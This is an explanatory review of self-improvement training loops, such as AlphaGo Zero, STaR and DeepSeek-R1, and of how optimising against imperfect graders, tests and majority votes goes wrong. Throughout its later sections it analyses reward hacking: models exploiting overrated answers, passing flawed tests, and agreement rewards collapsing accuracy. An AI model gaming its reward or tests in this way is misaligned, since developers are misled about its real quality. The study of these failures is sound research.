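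The first few added agents help most. Accuracy in Choi and colleagues' discussions generally rose as the number of agents increased from one to five. In Kohli's panel, the first five judges supplied 90% of the independence that all nine achieved. An analysis that Choi and colleagues cite lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, and other studies they cite found that a single agent with a good prompt can do better than a team.

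### When agreement pays better than being right

A group can become more united without becoming more accurate. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tracked agents through logic puzzles, grouping them by whether they began in the majority. Those that started in a correct majority finished with the right answer over 97% of the time for every model. When the majority was wrong, some models were much less able to correct themselves. The weaker ones seemed unable to judge the quality of the opinions they read, which leaves them little to go on except how many agents are on each side.

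Two of the remedies that Choi and colleagues tried encourage conformity on purpose. In one, an agent keeps its answer whenever it matches the majority. In the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the Qwen team's average to about 76% because the first majority was usually right. Neither matched the 77% from a simple vote. When most of the agents make the same mistake, these rules would make it harder for the one that hasn't to change the result.

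Confidence can mislead a group in a similar way. If agents give more weight to confident colleagues, an agent rewarded for persuading others should always claim to be certain. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by basing the reward on the answer key. Leaving out constants, an agent that states a confidence w, as a probability, receives log w if it is right and log(1 − w) if it is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time receives −0.61 on average if it says 70% and −1.39 if it says 99%, so it does better by reporting its confidence accurately. Without an answer key, the reward needs a substitute for correctness, and the easiest one to obtain is agreement among the agents.

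Kim and colleagues show what can happen when a model's own answers replace the answer key. They took the most accurate model from each of several developers and had it grade other models by comparing their answers with its own. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't give credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong. In a bootstrapping loop, the successor is supposed to become more accurate than its judge, but such a judge would mark it down on the questions where it had surpassed the judge.

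## Training a model on its own amplified answers

A judge like that would limit a bootstrapping loop to roughly the judge's own level. The loop that trained the Go program AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because the rules of Go determine the winner, however strong the players are.

M₀ is the fast model at the start of that loop. Training on M₀'s amplified answers produces M₁, which replaces M₀ in the next round.

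### How AlphaGo Zero improved

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a single neural network with two outputs. Given a position, the network produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. The initial network, M₀, had random weights, so both outputs were useless.

The amplifier was a tree search that ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed a line of moves from the current position until it reached a position the search hadn't examined. It favoured moves that had led to good positions, and moves that the network rated as likely but the search had rarely tried. The network then evaluated the new position, and the search added the result to the running average for every move on the path. The search recommended the moves it had visited most often.

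Suppose the network gives a particular capture a probability of 5%. If the capture keeps leading to good positions, the search might use half its simulations on that move, and training would then raise the network's probability for it towards 50%.

In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself. For every position in those games, training tried to minimise:

(z − v)² − π · log p

Here π is the search's set of move probabilities, and z is +1 if the player to move won the game and −1 if that player lost. The part with z pulls the network's estimate of the result towards the actual result, and the part with π pulls its move probabilities towards the search's. The full formula also adds a small penalty for large weights. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it in generating self-play games only if it won more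 than 55% of them.

After 72 hours of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the larger network reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Ord, in an essay for Forethought, puts the best human players in the low 3,000s, so the network alone played about as well as a professional.

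### Why it levelled off, and what the final score added

According to Ord, the plateau occurred because the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's choices. The search still added 2,130 points, so amplification was still working, but distillation had stopped working, presumably because a network that evaluates a position once can't reproduce everything that 1,600 simulations find. This limit differs from Christiano's fixed point, where amplifying a policy just gives the same policy back. If Ord is right, a larger network trained on the same searches should be able to improve further.

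The final score of each game gave the network information it couldn't have produced itself. Suppose training had replaced z with the search's own average, which consists mostly of the network's estimates. If the network overrated a certain corner formation, the search would tend to overrate it too, and the next network would learn the same mistake. With z in the formula, a player that keeps steering towards a bad formation loses games, and the estimate falls.

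To save computing time, the program resigned games when it estimated that it would lose. The researchers checked these estimates in the same way. They turned resignation off in a tenth of the games, played them to the end, and used the results to keep wrongful resignations below 5%.

They also trained a network of the same design to copy human experts. This network predicted professional moves better than the self-trained one, but the self-trained player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Copying experts was a different goal from winning games, and only training to win could take the program past the experts.

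### Expert Iteration, STaR and a loop without a score

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber independently developed the same cycle in 2017 and called it Expert Iteration. The "expert" is the search, which a network learns to imitate.

STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied a simpler version to language models. The model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and the researchers train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeat the process. When the model gets a question wrong, they show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Because the filter checks only the final answer, it also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one.

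Expert Iteration needs an external objective for its search, and STaR needs an answer key. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training loop for tasks that have neither, and their 2018 experiments gave the model X no feedback on whether its final answers were right. A hand-written expert, H, answered questions with help from copies of X, and the system recorded every subquestion and every combination of replies. A predictor, H′, learned from these records to imitate H, so each task needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H. H′ and copies of X answered far more questions together, and X trained on those answers. These steps ran in parallel, so H′ had to keep adjusting as X's replies changed.

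One task shows how ability spread from simple questions to harder ones. The model, X, receives a table that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each string of six binary digits, and must add up the entries that match a pattern such as 0??1?0, where a question mark can be either digit. The expert fills in the first question mark both ways, gets X's sum for each narrower pattern, and adds the two. At first X can learn only patterns with few question marks, because its replies to anything else are random. Once it has learned those, the expert's sums for slightly wider patterns become reliable and X learns them too, until it can total the whole table in one step.

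Errors accumulated as the questions got harder. X was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because the team needed several correct replies at once.

These experiments did contain ground truth. Whenever the expert asked for a single table entry, it received the correct value instead of X's guess. Larger answers were built from these values by addition, which is always correct if the inputs are. In Go, by contrast, the ground truth is the final score, which is used to evaluate earlier positions. Christiano and colleagues hope to use the method on questions such as which of two transit system designs is better. Answering that requires weighing construction costs against service to different neighbourhoods, and the weighing may still be unsound even if every cost is right.

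### Reasoning models as a source of training data

In January 2025, Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's o1 mattered more as a source of training data for its successors than as a product. When a model reaches the right answer after a long session, a developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. The next model should then find such answers more directly. Gwern connected this with Jones's result that more search soon stops helping unless the network behind it improves. A company that has run the search already has the examples it needs to improve the network.

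Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI sold access to the expensive o1-pro instead of spending the computing power on training. If the argument holds, the public may never see a company's strongest models, only cheaper ones distilled from them. But Gwern was guessing at OpenAI's methods from outside, and acknowledged that this kind of training might produce one sudden jump in benchmark scores before progress returned to normal.

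The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own recipe that month, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program compared each answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. Training then strengthened or weakened each answer according to its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

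If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

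The formula also shows that the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 answers are wrong or all 16 are right, because no answer is then better than the average.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started again from the original base model. It first trained this model on readable examples of reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the resulting model generated about 600,000 reasoning samples, all with correct answers, for a further stage of training that also used about 200,000 samples of other kinds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that R1-Zero generated the earlier readable examples and that there were more than 100,000 of them, whereas DeepSeek's report gives the number as "thousands". On the textbook's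 account, DeepSeek went through the cycle of reinforcement learning and training on the resulting model's answers about twice to produce R1.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned to play well without the search, but R1's samples include the reasoning, so a model trained on them learns to think at length more productively rather than skip the thinking. Ord describes the more ambitious version, in which M₁ learns to give the amplified model's final answer without the hidden steps. Gwern's trimmed transcripts would fall somewhere between R1's approach and Ord's.

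DeepSeek used fixed rules to grade mathematics, code and logic because it had found that learned graders are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Helpfulness can't be graded by such rules, so DeepSeek used learned graders for it. It limited them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because using them for longer could also lead to reward hacking.

### What further rounds add

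In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the cycle five times with a small Qwen model. In each round, the model tried 1,000 puzzles in each of three domains, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. A program checked the plans, and the next model trained on the shortest valid plan any model had found for each puzzle. By the fifth round, the model solved about three times as many puzzles as at the start in two of the domains and five times as many in the third. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

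The puzzles were the same in every round, so some of the rise may come from memorizing solutions that an earlier model had found by luck. Memorization can't explain all of it, because some model has to find a long plan before a later one can memorize it. In a block-stacking domain, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth-round model found many of up to 35.

Corrêa and colleagues also prove that training only on valid answers moves a model in the same direction as a basic form of reinforcement learning that gives 1 for a valid answer and 0 for anything else. Filtering therefore amounts to a reward. They point out that the public already does some of this filtering unintentionally, because people tend to post the model outputs they like and developers train the next model on text collected from the web. Nobody designed that reward, and it could conflict with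 a developer's safety training.

Two 2026 projects in formal mathematics, where a program can check every proof, also found that gains shrink quickly over repeated rounds of training. *ImProver 2* trained a model to rewrite proofs to make them, for example, shorter or more modular. Nearly all the improvement came within two or three rounds, and later rounds added nothing or made the results worse, apparently because the model had already learned the most common and useful patterns. *OptProver* trained a model to prove theorems. The first round gave the largest gain and each later one gave less, because the remaining problems were the hard ones.

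*Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) starts from models that have reached this point. Its training set contains only problems that a model failed 64 times in a row after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A model learns almost nothing from such problems in ordinary training because there are no successful attempts to reinforce. The researchers therefore search for a solution by continuing from a failed attempt, and if the continuation fails too, they continue from that.

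Large developers disclose less about repetition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained more than ten specialist models, each with reinforcement learning in its own field, and distilled them all into one student model. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. This corrects mistakes the student actually makes, which might never appear in the specialists' own answers. The process is amplification and distillation at commercial scale, but with only one merger, so it gives little idea of what a tenth merger would add.

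### How anyone knows the longer answer is better

A reader of Gwern's argument pointed out that Go, simple code and formal proofs all have ground truth. The reader asked how we could tell that an answer after long thought is better than the first guess when the task is a book summary or a proof in ordinary English.

Another reader suggested scoring the individual steps of a solution. If a model explores a tree of attempts at a problem with a known answer, the steps that often lead to right answers probably matter, and a grader can learn to recognise them. The first reader asked who decides which steps are likely to lead to a right answer when the answer isn't known. If a model decides, the loop can't improve much beyond what that model knows. Readers also noticed that rStar-Math, the project offered as a supporting example, had relied on a much larger model to get started.

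The second reader proposed scoring a summary by asking a model to reconstruct the book from it. This needs no human grading, but it measures how much information the summary preserves, regardless of importance. A dense list of names and dates might therefore score higher than a page that explains the plot.

A simulator is a better candidate because we can compare its predictions with what it simulates. But those comparisons can be slow or impossible. A third reader pointed out that generating hundreds of predictions a day in the life sciences helps little if testing each one takes months in a laboratory, and that nobody has the right answers to questions about how history might have gone differently.

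For mathematics, a developer could translate each English proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check it. Gwern worried that applying such a strict standard too early would leave the loop with too few solutions to learn from. If one attempt in 1,000 gives a useful solution by loose standards, there may be none by strict ones. A developer could instead let the model solve problems any way it can at first, and demand rigour later. In one test of *DeepSeek-V4*, the model similarly wrote and filtered informal solutions before an agent used them to guide a formal proof. Even then, Lean can confirm only that a theorem is true, and Gwern asked how the loop would distinguish a valuable new theorem from an ugly triviality.

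Ord suggests extending the method to essays by having a model write many, edit them over several rounds, and keep the ones that score best for originality, importance and lack of detectable errors. But this filter would let through errors that its judge can't detect. Pan and colleagues found a related problem with college essays, where the judge's scores for GPT-3.5's revisions rose but human scores did not.

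DeepSeek tried something close to this with DeepSeek-V4, which graded its own answers against written criteria on tasks that are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning improved both its answers and its grading. The company reports robust scores from only a small set of human annotations. But a model that grades its own answers may well miss the mistakes it made in writing them.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey these and other substitutes for human judgement, including a model's own certainty and the agreement among its samples. They conclude that a reward is more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation when it depends less on independent evidence. They add that a loop needs a supply of suitable problems. Some systems have one model set problems for another, adjusting the difficulty as the solver improves. The risk is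 that the setter, the solver and the judge all adapt to one another while performance by any outside standard does not improve.

### Where the cycle might stall

Ord thinks it is far from clear that the cycle would improve language models as much as it improved AlphaGo Zero. Progress might level off quickly, or each distillation might need a much larger model than the last. Each round might take too long, or the cycle might need too many rounds, and the engineering could take years.

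The published experiments partly support the first worry, since their gains shrank within about three rounds. But the experiments were short. At 25,000 games a round, AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run comes to about 1,160 rounds, and the first five would have been a poor guide to its final strength. The proof and planning studies also used fixed methods, whereas a developer with a large budget would change the problems and the model along the way.

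Growth in model size is harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero's network remained 2,130 Elo points weaker without search than with it, which shows that a network of fixed size can fall far short of its own search. Language models can avoid this gap by continuing to think at length, as R1 does, but then they have to spend compute on that thinking again in every later round.

The time each round takes may be the more serious obstacle. In Go, the network gets a training target from the search at every position, as well as the result at the end of the game. Late in its training, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens on a problem, and it was rewarded only for getting the final answer right and using the right format. For a task such as running a research project, a single reward could take weeks.

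Ord also mentions that the cycle could partly succeed, bringing superhuman ability in fields such as mathematics and coding but not in every field. DeepSeek's recipes already make that division, using fixed rules to judge work that can be checked and a model to judge the rest.

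## How selecting by an imperfect measure goes wrong

Selecting the answers a judge scores highest also favors answers the judge has overrated. Even one round of selection can therefore go well or badly, depending on how large the judge's errors can get and which answers they affect.

### How much of a high score is real

Suppose a model writes many answers to one question and a grader scores each one. The score is U = V + X, where V is the answer's true quality and X is the grader's error. Assume for now that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The average quality is then 0, and about one answer in six has a quality above 1.

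An answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Since V and X have the same distribution, neither is likely to have contributed more than the other, and their expected contributions have to add up to 4. More generally, if both are normal with mean 0:

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a proof of this formula. If the error variance were 4 instead of 1, the true value would on average be only a fifth of a high score.

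*Best-of-n* means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If quality and grading error have equal variances, the best of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.5 and an average quality of about 1.8. From the same 100 answers, a perfect grader would pick one with an average quality of 2.5. The imperfect grader needs about 3,000 answers to match that. More selection still helps, since the best of 10,000 has an average score of about 5.4 and an average quality of 2.7.

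The even split depends on how quickly large normal errors become rare. A score of 5.4 could come from a quality of 2.7 and an error of 2.7, or from average quality and an error of 5.4. The first combination is about 1,500 times more likely, because two fairly unusual values together are much less rare than one extreme value.

The error could instead have the density 2 / (π(1 + x²)²), a rescaled version of Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose variance is also 1. This distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Here it falls roughly as 0.21/x³. An error above 10 occurs about once in 4,800 answers, compared with once in 10²³ for the normal error.

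| Answers drawn | Score, normal error | Quality, normal error | Score, heavy-tailed error | Quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.06 |

With the heavy-tailed error, an answer chosen from a million is barely better than one chosen at random. Quality almost never exceeds 5, so a score of 81 must be nearly all error. An ordinary accuracy test could easily favour this grader, because 82% of its errors are smaller than 1, compared with 68% of the normally distributed errors.

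*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. Suppose we accept only answers that score above a threshold t, and the score's error is independent of true quality. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the tail of true quality, the expected quality of the accepted answers approaches the average for all answers as t rises. If large errors become rare fast enough, as normally distributed errors do, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the accepted answers rises without limit.

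The favourable result requires the grader's errors to be independent of the answers' true quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a grader that makes no errors on very good or very bad answers, but makes normally distributed errors, with mean 0 and variance 4, on answers whose quality is between −1 and 1. These errors have light tails, yet stronger selection can't find excellent answers. Extremely high scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers, because a very large error on one of those is more likely than an equally large true quality. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of the selected answers approaches 0 as selection gets stronger, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the better mediocre answers need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score.

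### Measuring the pressure

The number of answers drawn is a natural measure of how hard best-of-n optimises, but it doesn't apply to methods that retrain the model. Researchers therefore often use *KL divergence*, which measures how far a new distribution P has moved from an original one, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, we can calculate the divergence by ranking all the answers the model might give from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n draws has density nqⁿ⁻¹ at rank q. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives:

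KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. It grows only logarithmically, so drawing 10,000 answers instead of 100 roughly doubles it.

The formula assumes that scores never tie and that the model almost never gives the same answer twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula otherwise gives an upper bound on the divergence. If a model can answer only yes or no, each half of the time, always choosing the better answer produces a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats for 100 draws. It is therefore more accurate for essays than for multiple-choice questions.

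### What a KL penalty leaves open

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to score well with it. The reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, so developers commonly penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. Training then tries to maximise:

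average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with a divergence as close to zero as we like.

With the heavy-tailed error above, suppose a model behaves as before, except that once in 100,000 answers it gives one that the grader overrates by more than a million points. Its average reward rises by more than 10, while true quality hardly changes. The original model would have given such an answer about once in 5 × 10¹⁸ attempts. These answers are now far more likely, but still so rare that the total divergence from the original model is only about 0.0003 nats. Choosing the better of two answers produces over 600 times as much divergence.

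So a small KL divergence from the original model doesn't guarantee that a high reward reflects high quality. If quality has a light tail, a model that stays close to the original in KL terms also has nearly the same average quality. Developers could therefore see a very high reward and a low divergence even though the answers had hardly improved.

Replacing the KL penalty with a fixed limit may not help. Kwa and colleagues consider a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the grader and how severely. Once exploits supply most of the reward, the model can gain more by making them more severe than by keeping its ordinary answers good. They expect quality to end up near its starting level, but their argument is informal and based on a simplified setup. They also note that training may never find exploits that add almost no KL divergence, even if they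 exist.

Their tests of two open reward models were fairly reassuring. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, though scores for random text were ambiguous in one case. They also searched for token sequences that one of the reward models would overrate. Using the best of these in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence from the original model of about 13 nats, roughly the same as from choosing the best of 1.7 million samples. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and other graders may have heavier tails.

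### The curves from 2022 and what has changed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how selection affects quality. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers from a GPT-3 model, and the researchers trained smaller proxy graders on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded the gold model's scores.

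With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly quality first improves, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both depend on the method and the grader. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak at about 1,400 answers and return to its starting level at nearly 200 billion. Best-of-n is a weak optimiser in the sense that moving further takes vastly more answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further because each step starts from the last.

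The researchers devised the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger graders and graders trained on more comparisons withstood optimization better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on the training settings.

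Independent, normally distributed errors in the scores can't explain why the curves turn down. Such errors could make selection less efficient, but expected quality would still rise with the score. The researchers attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches answers unlike those the grader learned from. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that error and quality were not independent, though they also allow that the proxies' errors may have been heavy-tailed.

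Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a limit on KL divergence that is safe for one method may not suit another.

The 2022 experiment didn't produce a clear rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL limit and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, they prove that:

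gain in quality ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The amount of data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about the quality of any others. Even a grader that knew which of those answers was best could gain no more than the best of 2M random draws, and that maximum gain grows very slowly with M. If every answer is relevant, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

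Aouad and colleagues recommend raising the KL limit, K, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, M. A smaller K wastes some of what the grader has learned, while a larger one risks over-optimising. For best-of-n, their bounds leave open whether the number of answers should grow more like M or more like its square root.

They tested the rule using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions and found the number of answers that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and log M itself explained 99.0%. When they added noise to the labels, log M fitted slightly better for that proxy. The experiments therefore support very slow growth but only weakly support the exact square-root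 form.

The new rule suggests how the limit should change with more data, but the theory doesn't predict when optimising against a real grader starts to do harm. Its ideal grader gives every answer its correct expected quality based on the available comparisons, so more optimisation with that grader would never lower expected quality. In the experiment, the researchers used the gold model to find the peak. A developer without one sees only the proxy's score, which keeps rising. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, because nobody has a mathematical description of how the proxy differs from what people want.

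### A rare answer that wins

Selection can also fail when scores have a narrow range and large errors are impossible. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

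The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. The third answer has so much of this feature that it gets the highest reward despite having the lowest quality.

On ordinary outputs, the reward looks like a good measure. Its correlation with quality is 0.88, because the model usually gives one of the first two answers, which the reward ranks correctly. The average quality is 0.743. Gans considers reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ, which in this case multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. As λ approaches zero, the model gives the third answer almost every time, and average quality falls toward 0.4.

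Best-of-n leads to the same outcome, since the third answer wins whenever it appears among the n drawn:

| Answers drawn | Chance that the third answer wins | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Drawing four answers helps because the first answer usually beats the second. With 20 draws, the rare bad answer is selected often enough to cancel the improvement. A developer who tested this system with four draws would see quality improve and might reasonably conclude that more draws would help even more.

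In this example, the damage depends on both how often the model produces the bad answer and how much the grader overrates it. If the third answer appeared once in a million attempts, best-of-100 would almost never find it, but reinforcement learning could still make it common if it appeared during training and received a reward. A test on ordinary outputs would probably miss it.

### Tests that let mistakes through

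Software tests and answer keys don't depend on a learned sense of quality, but like STaR's filter, they can reward a lucky guess. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts them among the imperfect proxies.

An imperfect test also limits what a model can gain from trying again. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly with probability a on each independent attempt. The test passes every correct solution, but also passes a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until a solution passes, the probability that this solution is correct is:

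a / (a + (1 − a)f)

With a = 20% and f = 10%, this gives 71%. More attempts raise the chance that some solution passes, but not the chance that a passing solution is correct. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt would still do better. A sound proof checker removes this ceiling because it passes only valid proofs, so f is zero.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two sets of short programming problems. They used the standard tests as the verifier, then ran much more extensive tests on the programs that passed. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

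Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The faulty programs that passed also tended to follow instructions about naming and layout less well.

Repeated attempts can even lower the average accuracy of the solutions that pass. The chance of a false pass on any one problem doesn't change, but a model solves most of the easy problems in its first few attempts, so later passes come mainly from hard problems, where more of the passing solutions are wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program is four times the reward for a correct one, accepting a passing solution is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. With that penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even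 though there was no penalty for making more attempts.

These figures come from older models and small programs, and the best number of attempts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The formula for the ceiling applies more widely, but anyone using it has to measure f again when the model changes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because a stronger model produces fewer wrong outputs. If it is right 90% of the time and the test passes 30% of its mistakes, 97% of its passing solutions are still correct.

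Adding more AI judges may not help. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, when judges share blind spots, a larger panel can be more likely than a smaller one to accept a wrong answer. Condorcet's formula implies this when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Selection without a written score

Deliberation, reflection and consultation involve the same kind of selection, even when nobody writes down a score. A model deliberating about a research idea tries several lines of argument, drops those that seem weak and builds on those that seem strong. Its proxy for merit is how strong an argument seems. If merit and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the argument that seems strongest out of 100 is expected to be about half as far above the mean as it seems.

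A model that thinks until it reaches an answer that looks right is also resampling against an imperfect verifier. Its first answer to an easy question is usually correct, and it stops there, but it may reject several answers to a hard question before accepting a wrong one that looks convincing. This may partly explain why longer reasoning often went with lower accuracy on the logic puzzles that Gema and colleagues used.

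In reflection, the model decides whether to keep a draft or replace it. Choosing the better of two versions applies little selection pressure, but each revision starts from the previous winner, so the pressure accumulates. The reviser also sees the criticism and can write to satisfy it, as the writer of one essay did in Pan and colleagues' study, so it may not need many drafts to raise its score.

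Consultation requires some way to choose among the replies. A vote selects the most common answer, and a discussion selects whatever persuades the participants. Someone who asks 100 copies for advice and follows the most convincing reply is using best-of-100 with their own judgement as the grader. In the discussion of HCH, cousin_it worried about a "universal answer", which would be an extreme case of grading error because its persuasiveness would have nothing to do with its quality.

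Informal selection is harder to limit because nobody counts the rejected candidates. A developer using best-of-n can record n and reduce it if outside checks show quality falling. But a model may discard arguments without writing them down, and a person may keep asking until a reply sounds right and then remember only that reply. In both cases, the final answer doesn't show how many alternatives were rejected.

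## When a model's own judgement becomes its training reward

A model can choose among its own answers without any outside score, and training can use that choice as a reward. A developer has the model answer a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and reinforces the attempts that reached it. This requires no answer key, so it could in principle work on questions that no person can answer. But the reward now comes from the model being trained, so every update that changes its answers also changes how they are judged.

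### Rewarding the majority

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) call their version self-rewarded training. In each step, the model makes 32 attempts at each of 16 questions. A program finds the most common final answer to each question, gives a reward of 1 to the attempts that match it and 0 to the rest, and updates the model by reinforcement learning. Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts at a question give 12, another 10 give 15, and the rest give various other answers. The update makes the 14 attempts more likely and the other 18 less likely, even if the correct answer is 15.

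In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that for a single question, this reward drives the probability of the most common answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Their proof sketch treats the model as a table with a separate adjustable weight for every possible answer, and assumes that the same answer wins every vote. Each update then rewards only that answer, so its probability keeps rising. Since the probability can't exceed 1, they conclude that it converges to 1.

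That last step has a gap, because a quantity can keep rising and still level off at 0.8. A more general formula in the same paper closes it. With a reward of 1 for the winning answer and 0 for all others, it gives:

rate of change of p = p²(1 − p)² + p² · (sum of the squared probabilities of the other answers)

This rate is positive until p reaches 1, so p can't level off earlier.

The assumption about votes is less secure. If the top two answers have probabilities of 40% and 35%, the second beats the first in about a third of 32-sample votes, and training then strengthens the second. Chance early in training can therefore affect which answer takes over. A real model also uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question changes its answers to others.

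The reward is highest when all of a model's attempts at each question agree, so a model that answers 1 to every question gets the same maximum reward as one that is always right.

### When agreement rises and accuracy doesn't

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or 919 from past AIME competitions, training on majority-vote answers worked about as well as training on the correct answers. With each training set, the model's best score was roughly double its original score.

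The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final score from that training, and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the agreement reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its original behaviour, despite a small KL penalty.

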